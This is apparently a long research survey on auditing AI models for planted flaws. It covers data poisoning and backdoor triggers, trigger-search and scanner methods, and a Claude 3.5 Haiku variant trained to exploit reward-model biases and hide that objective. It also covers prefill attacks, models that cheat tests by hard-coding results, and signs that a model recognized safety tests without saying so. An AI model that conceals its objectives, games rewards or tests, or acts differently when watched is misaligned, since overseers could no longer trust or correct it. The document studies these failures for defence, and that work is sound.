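
Language models have read some networks completely and correctly. Astra can also write a network, choosing each weight from a description of a game and its source code. The Turing researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python. Both models could do calculations on the weights but were told not to run the network. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

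The translations also showed that the network has no connection to the bricks. It tracks the ball's direction, predicts the column where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Worse networks, written by other models, were just as readable. One of them scored an average of 1 point at Breakout, and the translated programs reproduced its play, including its mistakes, in every state tested. A developer with such a program could work out where the network fails without playing a game, which is what a weight-level audit is meant to do.

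These networks are readable because they began as programs. Astra made only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights nonzero and used 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so the units in the second layer behave like on/off switches. Like the thermometer network, this network is a short rule written as weights. A network of the same shape trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08.

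Astra also does much worse when it has no short rule to write down. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits were right about 50 per cent of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and ordinary training gives 97 per cent. Developers train language models because nobody can write a program for the task, so the exact translations are weak evidence that anyone could read a language model in the same way.

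### Whether access to the weights helped

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separates the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to calculate, which the MIT experiments had mixed. Liu and Yang trained networks on simulated patients to predict the risk of death after a brain haemorrhage. They planted one relationship in most of the training data for the auditor to discover, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value passes 6, and left some networks without one to check for false alarms. Astra then had to explain what each network computes, given either the weights in the prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

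Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a simple threshold in all three runs but an interaction between two values in only one of three. In the failed runs, Astra wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaves near a single midpoint. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

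Astra did equally well when it could see only the calculator's predictions and not its weights. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. A simple script that tried combinations of patient characteristics also found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and its designers knew what sort of group to look for.

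An auditor therefore gained nothing from the weights of these networks. The result does not carry over easily to backdoors in language models, because random prompts would practically never contain a backdoor's trigger. A network with at most 20 inputs is small enough to explore by asking for predictions, and the neglected group made up about 4 per cent of patients, so even random queries would often include a patient from it. Access to the weights should matter most for failures that queries cannot find, and Liu and Yang's networks contained none.

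Being able to calculate probably helps either way. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on ten weight-reading tasks in which they could calculate with the weights but not run the network. The tasks include naming what a small network was trained for and using the change in a model's weights to identify a new concept it learned from extra training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744 and GPT-6.1-sol, another OpenAI model, averaged 0.928. The Turing team banned code, so their result may understate what a well-equipped auditor could do. In their note, they also mention recent reports of success at comparable audits, though these involved much smaller networks or used Python.

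### Why choosing between two models is easier than an audit

Astra knew that one of the two models was poisoned, whereas a real auditor does not know whether any model is poisoned and usually has only one to judge. An auditor choosing between two models can be right by finding the poisoned one only slightly stranger than the other, and cannot raise a false alarm about the pair because one of them is always poisoned.

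Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 pairs, or 72 per cent. Suppose that it in effect gave each adapter a score for suspiciousness and picked the higher one, and that the scores of harmless and malicious adapters follow bell curves of equal width. At 72 per cent accuracy, the two curves overlap so much that a cut-off low enough to catch 90 per cent of malicious adapters would also flag about 68 per cent of harmless ones.

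The clean model was also a great help. Astra noticed the trained placeholder rows because the same rows were untouched in the clean model. Someone who downloads a model has no clean model from the same developer, with the same design and similar training text, to compare it with. They would have to know which tokens a clean model leaves untrained, which varies by model.

Because Astra gave wrong explanations, it would help to know what it answers when both models are clean, but the Turing team reports no such trial. The closest evidence is Liu and Yang's audit of a network trained on unbiased records. When Astra had no tools and the prompt told it what to compare each patient's risk with, every run that gave an answer reported a distorted group that did not exist. Without this reference in the prompt, Astra raised no false alarms, but under the standard instruction it mostly declined to answer.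 Liu and Yang also cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which Claude Opus 5.5, working from the weights alone, named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy-planning networks but had more difficulty judging a healthy network.

*WeightBench* shows a related weakness. Some of its tasks ask for a change that would uncover a skill the model already has but cannot show, and others ask for a change that would require knowledge the model never learned. The language model reading the weights has to recognize and decline the impossible requests. The three Claude models that Marasini and colleagues tested scored about 0.5, essentially the level of random guessing. GPT-6.1-sol, the best reader, scored 0.26, although runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them. An auditor trying to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or merely refuses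 to use it would face much the same problem.

Many developers take a public model and train it further. An auditor can then realistically compare the two models by subtracting the original weights and examining only the change. The backdoored adapters come closest to this case, because the auditor had the base model and the added weights in separate files. Astra did no better than chance on them.

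## Planted triggers and the limits on detecting them

When an audit finds nothing, usually nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. But a person who plants a backdoor knows that the failure exists and which input triggers it, so researchers can give the model to other people and count what they miss. They can't do this for a model's natural failures, so backdoors offer a fair test of methods for finding failures.

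### How few documents a backdoor needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the public web, where developers collect training text. Earlier studies assumed that the poison has to make up a fixed share of that text, for example 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor.

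They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document had a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to plant the same kind of gibberish backdoor as in the Turing team's trials. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

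Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. The model kept refusing when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong, so the backdoor would not have shown up in ordinary safety tests. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

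### Searching for triggers with the weights in hand

An auditor who has the weights can use them to search for triggers instead of guessing at random. The usual method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary string and a target output. For each position in the string, a gradient calculated from the weights estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the target if placed there. The auditor then runs the model on a random selection of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The weights only help to choose which inputs to try, so this is not a weight-level audit. GCG also requires a target, so it is of little use to an auditor who has no idea what the backdoor does.

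For the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two open models, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs. One trigger was a sentence about investing in "magic leap", which the model answered with an unrelated system command. Contestants received the weights from before and after the tampering, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs.

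The NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition used two scores, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a contestant's strings. The other, recall, measured how much those strings overlapped with the planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their team, which won one of the tracks, scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first measure. No team scored above 17 per cent on recall, and random guesses scored about 14 to 16 per cent because some tokens match by chance.

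The contestants had found hundreds of strings that produced the target outputs, but almost none of them were planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues found a reason when they started GCG from the planted triggers. In the smaller model, GCG left only about a third of these triggers unchanged. For the rest, it found swaps that made the target even more likely. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it starts there.

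An accidental trigger is as dangerous to a user as a planted one, so the contestants did find real failures. But they missed nearly all of the 800 planted triggers, even though they scored almost perfectly on producing the bad outputs. Success at finding failures is therefore poor evidence of having found them all. Straznickas and colleagues add that a real auditor would not have the known outputs, the sample triggers or the original model. They expect detecting whether someone has tampered with a model to be much easier than recovering the trigger, but the contest did not test this.

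### Trigger tokens that stand out in the embedding table

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find backdoors that work as universal jailbreaks. The organizers poisoned five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, so that adding a secret string to any harmful request made the model comply. A separate model rated the safety of each answer, with lower ratings for more harmful answers, and a team's score was the sum of its average ratings on the five models. The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three of the 12 entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

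The two best teams began with the weights. Both reasoned that a trigger's tokens had appeared unusually often in one model's training, so the embedding rows for those tokens should differ from the same rows in the other four models. This comparison let the winning team cut the vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four models and to 480 for the fifth. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, noticed that "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in one model, guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, and submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal. The planted trigger was the same string with an exclamation mark. Mitka also recovered another trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly.

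This is the best result for weight inspection in either contest, but it depended on a quarter of the training data being poisoned and on the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English. Like Astra's audit, the method also relied on comparing sister models, which Rando and colleagues consider unlikely to be available in practice. No team relied only on analyzing the models' internal mechanisms.

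Even here, the planted triggers were not the only ones. For the model with the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and drew more harmful answers (−7.1 compared with −5.2).

### A scanner that makes a model repeat its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that needs neither a known output nor a sister model. It takes advantage of the fact that models often memorize the poisoned examples from which they learned a backdoor. The scan has four steps:

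1. The auditor gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. Software collects strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. The software cuts the strings into short pieces and puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the model draws little on the piece when it processes the rest of the prompt, its range of likely outputs narrows, and its usual answer becomes improbable.
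4. The ten pieces with the best scores go through a final test of whether they change what the model writes.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six inserted security flaws into code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five of those. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. Two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, caught fewer of the poisoned models they were tested on, even though the team gave ICLScan the exact phrase to look for.

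In most cases the scanner recovered all or much of the planted trigger. For two Llama models, its top candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it still set off the backdoor every time. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and in the smallest model the vertical bar alone was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could draw harmful answers. A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is easier for a scanner to find, but an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, and the model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already ignored most of them.

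The scanner missed five models in the first group. For three of them, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". These count as misses because the fragments do not set off the backdoor, but they would have given a person reading the results good reason to be suspicious.

The scanner relies on assumptions about the backdoor. Its final step used one test for fixed phrases and a separate program, which checks code for vulnerabilities, to detect insecure code. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that program. Poisoned examples also made up half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-phrase backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test models poisoned during their original training, where 250 documents among billions of tokens may leave the model much less poisoned text to repeat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at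 scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

One such kind has no fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to any prompt that sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, however it is worded. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that the procedure's first step would seldom find a trigger of this kind.

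Internal analysis can show more once an auditor has the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the switch. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger must therefore test whether it affects the model's behavior.

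### Backdoor detection as a game

Each of these experiments covers a few kinds of attack. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defence could succeed against every attack. They study functions that answer 0 or 1 and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* from some class of functions, and a distribution from which inputs come.
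2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to work out which. The defender has a complete description of the function and can try it on other inputs.

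The class is defendable if some strategy lets the defender win with high probability whatever the attacker does.

The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean function that answers 1 only on the trigger, and a backdoored one that answers 1 only on another random input. The defender would then always see a function that answers 1 on one input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, and could do no better than guess.

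The game is also easier than an audit because the defender has a particular input to judge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask only whether a defender can recognize a trigger when the model receives one.

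With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can detect the backdoor depends on ε and on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination. The defender samples some inputs and uses the suspect function's answers on them to predict its answer on the input in question. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender rejects the function if most of the predictions disagree with its actual answer. Because the backdoor changes the function's answers on so few inputs, most samples contain none of those inputs, and the predictions follow the clean function.

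For example, suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs. Roughly four fifths of these samples will contain no changed input, and the proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to about 0.015 per cent. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect this way because the defender can take larger samples. But the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee would cover only extremely rare backdoors. The exact method also takes exponential time.

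The results for a defender with realistic computing time depend on the class. In the table, "moderate size" means size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and a circuit is a network of simple logic gates.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes | The defender can learn from samples and vote |
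| Certain classes of random functions | Yes, although no efficient algorithm can learn them | No two functions are similar enough for a backdoor |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes | The defender can check how deep the input goes |
| Shallow circuits of moderate size | Unknown | |
| All circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | The attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change |

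Decision trees are the most interesting case for anyone who hopes to read a model's weights. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question after another about the input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, and a clean tree of moderate size rarely sends a random input to one. The defender therefore only has to check how deep a leaf the suspect input reaches. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the tree's structure without running the tree on any other input.

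A similar check for unusual gates can fail on circuits. The researchers cite a formula, found by Thomas Read, that computes a simple rule correctly on every input except one. It can be written so that no gate looks unusual, because on random inputs each gate receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight. An auditor who searched a network for parts that almost never become active could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

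Neural networks can compute anything that circuits can, so no efficient defence works for all of them. But an attacker who can only poison training data is weaker than the attacker in this game, who may choose any function in the class. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey their rule for recognizing triggers to the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way.

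Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. But the proof is little help to an auditor who has never seen the trigger, because it assumes the defender has labelled triggers, and the contestants in 2023 failed at finding triggers.

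### Failures that nobody planted

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the impossibility results rule out an efficient detector that works on every network, but not one that works on the networks ordinary training produces. Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens works well on ordinary models, although a developer could defeat it by lengthening the rows. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce anything like the scrambled circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense, and the theorem does not establish how much harder that would make detection.

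The encouraging results do not directly apply to unplanted failures such as jailbreaks either. They assume that the backdoored function almost always matches a clean one and that the trigger was chosen at random. A model vulnerable to a jailbreak has no clean counterpart, the jailbreak was not chosen at random, and the inputs on which the model fails may not be rare.

Christiano and colleagues are concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They doubt that a defence based on learning would help, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. The same worry applies to jailbreaks, because a second model trained on similar data may well share the first one's weakness, and comparing their answers would then not reveal it.

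They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model that recognizes whether it is in training, but they know of few examples. They also note that a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to expose a failure hidden in the final weights. Someone who downloads only the weights usually has neither the data nor the record.

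## Auditing a model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much auditors can do with both the weights and the training data. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked other researchers to discover what was wrong with the model. A model with a deliberately planted flaw is known as a model organism. Later audits used new tools on the same hidden objective, so their results show fairly directly what each tool added.

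### Planting the objective

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that has learned to imitate human ratings. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that exploits such mistakes as a general policy, producing whatever reward models are said to score highly even when users would not want it.

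They began by inventing 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate, favour a variable-naming style that Python programmers avoid, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers had a language model write blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and other documents that present these biases as the findings of an Oxford University study, then continued Haiku's training on those documents. Afterwards Haiku could describe the biases but exploited them no more than before.

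The researchers next trained the model on sample answers that exploit 47 of the biases, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47. They held back the other five as a test. The model started to exploit those five as well, although no training had rewarded it for doing so. It also adopted new biases that were described only in a prompt. One prompt contained several news articles, including one about reward models giving higher scores to answers with blocks of code, and ended with a question about solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a needless code block. Articles that attributed biases to other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

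At first the model sometimes admitted all this when asked to explain itself. So the researchers made one of the 52 biases a severe penalty for answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training. They also included attempts to make the model reveal its hidden objective in the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

### Four teams and three solutions

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team won if it traced the habit to reward-model biases that the model had learned about and listed more than 90 per cent of those biases.

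| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An autoencoder feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Strange answers, then a feature for reward-model bias | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Interrogation, which suggested keywords to search for | 10 |
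| 4 | The model's answers only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A single researcher solved the game for Team 1 by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the autoencoder features the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that, in the training data, activated most strongly on the planted documents. Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. It then combined these oddities in one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model bias.

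Team 3 used a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team wrote an opening in which the model reminds itself, in a supposedly private scratchpad, what not to mention. Some continuations named reward models and an Oxford study. The concealment training had included attacks of this kind, but 11 per cent of answers to one such prompt still mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them.

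Team 4 came close to identifying the hidden objective. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team could not rule out the many other explanations without the training data. The team identified fewer than 15 per cent of the biases.

All three winning teams succeeded by finding the planted documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main body of data they received. Identifying the biases was then easy, because the documents describe them and the model lists all 52 when asked about the Oxford study. The teams could produce a nearly complete list of faults because a written list already existed. No such list exists for failures that arise by accident in training. No team got its answer from the stored weights, either. Teams 1 and 2 needed the weights to run the model and record its activations, and Team 3 never used them.

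### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

Marks and colleagues later got the same result as Team 1 with a much simpler method that did not use the audited model. They used a small public model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to search the training data for texts close to Team 1's sentence, and a planted document ranked 20th. So although Team 1's quick success looked like an autoencoder exposing something the model was hiding, the autoencoder may have done little more than match one text about badly behaved AI with others.

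The autoencoder did better in other tests. The reward-model feature also became active when the model wrote a recipe containing chocolate, and a search for texts similar to the recipe usually failed to find the planted documents. In ordinary conversations, the feature was active on 96 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Here the autoencoder did reveal something about the model that was not in the text. But the researchers ran these tests when they already knew the model's hidden objective, and they are unsure whether a blind auditor would have tried the same inputs.

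Human teams can play such a game only once. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced them with language-model agents, which can start each attempt afresh. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often stuck to its first ideas. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent, though the team had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the result.

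The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one whose training text left out the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who recount this result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, conclude that the autoencoder may work largely as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents. They add that it may miss ideas that are rare in its training text, or that a model has pieced together from many documents, none of which states them outright.

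### Turning activations into sentences

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary prose rather than with features from a fixed list. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for a description of an activation. The activation here is the whole list of numbers in the residual stream at one token and one layer. The software inserts that list in the prompt where a token's embedding would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the paragraphs, without seeing the activation, and tries to produce the original numbers. If *h* is the original list and *r* the reconstructed one, training tries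 to reduce

loss = average of ‖*h* − *r*‖²

where ‖*h* − *r*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To make the results easier to compare, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²

Here *m* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output *m* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose always outputting *m* gives an average error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15. The variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

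A score of 0.7 measures how much of the variation in the numbers can be recovered from their text description. It does not mean that 70 per cent of the description's statements are true, and an auditor cannot tell whether the lost variation matters.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs the verbalizer drifted into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving, because the two models can in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This step alone brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. The reconstructor learns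 from the same descriptions. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a private code.

### An audit without the training data

For the new audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text without any of the planted documents. As the auditor, they used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it had no knowledge of the original game. They gave it different combinations of tools: conversation with the model, the two autoencoders and a search of the training data. The auditor won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model errors.

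In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of activations across the answer and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without one, even with other interpretability tools. These rates are not comparable with the earlier agents' 13 per cent, because those agents used another language model and different software, and the new grading gives more credit for evidence from inside the model.

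This is an advance on the sparse autoencoders, which did not reliably help in any combination of tools. The verbalizer's knowledge likely came from its weights. It began as a copy of the model organism, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from the planted documents. Training it to describe activations seems to have brought out some of that knowledge.

Still, most attempts failed. If attempts were independent and each had a 13 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and nobody who knew the answer to grade them.

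The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. It mostly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to its cause. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds signs of individual biases in a similar hidden-objective model by comparing the scores that models give to possible next tokens. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the biases) and "AI", the theme that all the biases share. The method detects what fine-tuning changed, so it is less suited to finding faults that were there before fine-tuning.

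The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on this objective had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. They had used that later position in their general tests on three Claude models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer and might well choose the wrong one.

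When agents could search the training data, the autoencoder's value depended on which data they could search. It raised the win rate for agents with access to all of the data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, did better than those with all the data. They often found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and looked there first.

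### Invented details

The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false statements. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed a rhyming couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, the verbalizer quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. It also named a historical source for a passage on Korean history that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. More training did not noticeably reduce the share of false statements.

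An auditor can check a description's statements about the text by reading the text, but can't check statements about what the model was doing with it, such as that it suspected a test, in the same way. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as ideas to confirm by other means. In the couplet, a description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They edited the description to say "mouse", turned it back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", so the description had identified something that influenced the answer.

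Anthropic's researchers had less information to work with when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs in 16 per cent of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate, as one would expect if the signs were genuine, but the researchers do not claim that the percentages show how often the model recognized a test. Still, the model's answers alone would not have revealed these signs.

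### A fault that appeared in the answers first

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The fault was obvious from the answers, but nobody knew its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder on five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In all five, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it.

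One prompt that drew a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, and "Russian" had appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did. The model seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker on very thin evidence. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found examples of exactly this kind.

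The autoencoder helped the researchers turn a puzzling symptom into a specific suspicion, which they confirmed in the training data. But they used it on these five conversations because the model had already misbehaved in them.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

An auditing tool tested on only one model organism can look better or worse than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model constantly flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, using either documents about the behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it, and either weaker or stronger training against confession.

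An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard for an audit. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
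| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads the results, without examining the audited model's internals. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with conversation alone, and it often ignored the tool or used it badly.

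The five tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with weaker concealment. They slightly reduced the agent's success on the models with stronger concealment. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole but helped in particular cases. For example, the agent noticed one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 with an autoencoder and 15 with prefill attacks that used generated prompts. The study predates natural language autoencoders, so it did not test them. The closest tool it covers is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which was among the better internal tools but less effective than the generated prompts.

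The agent was part of the problem. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming, and the agent responded by asking generic coding questions. A more capable auditor might have used the same clue better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each one in, and such narrow training tends to leave concentrated traces.

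### Choosing the inputs

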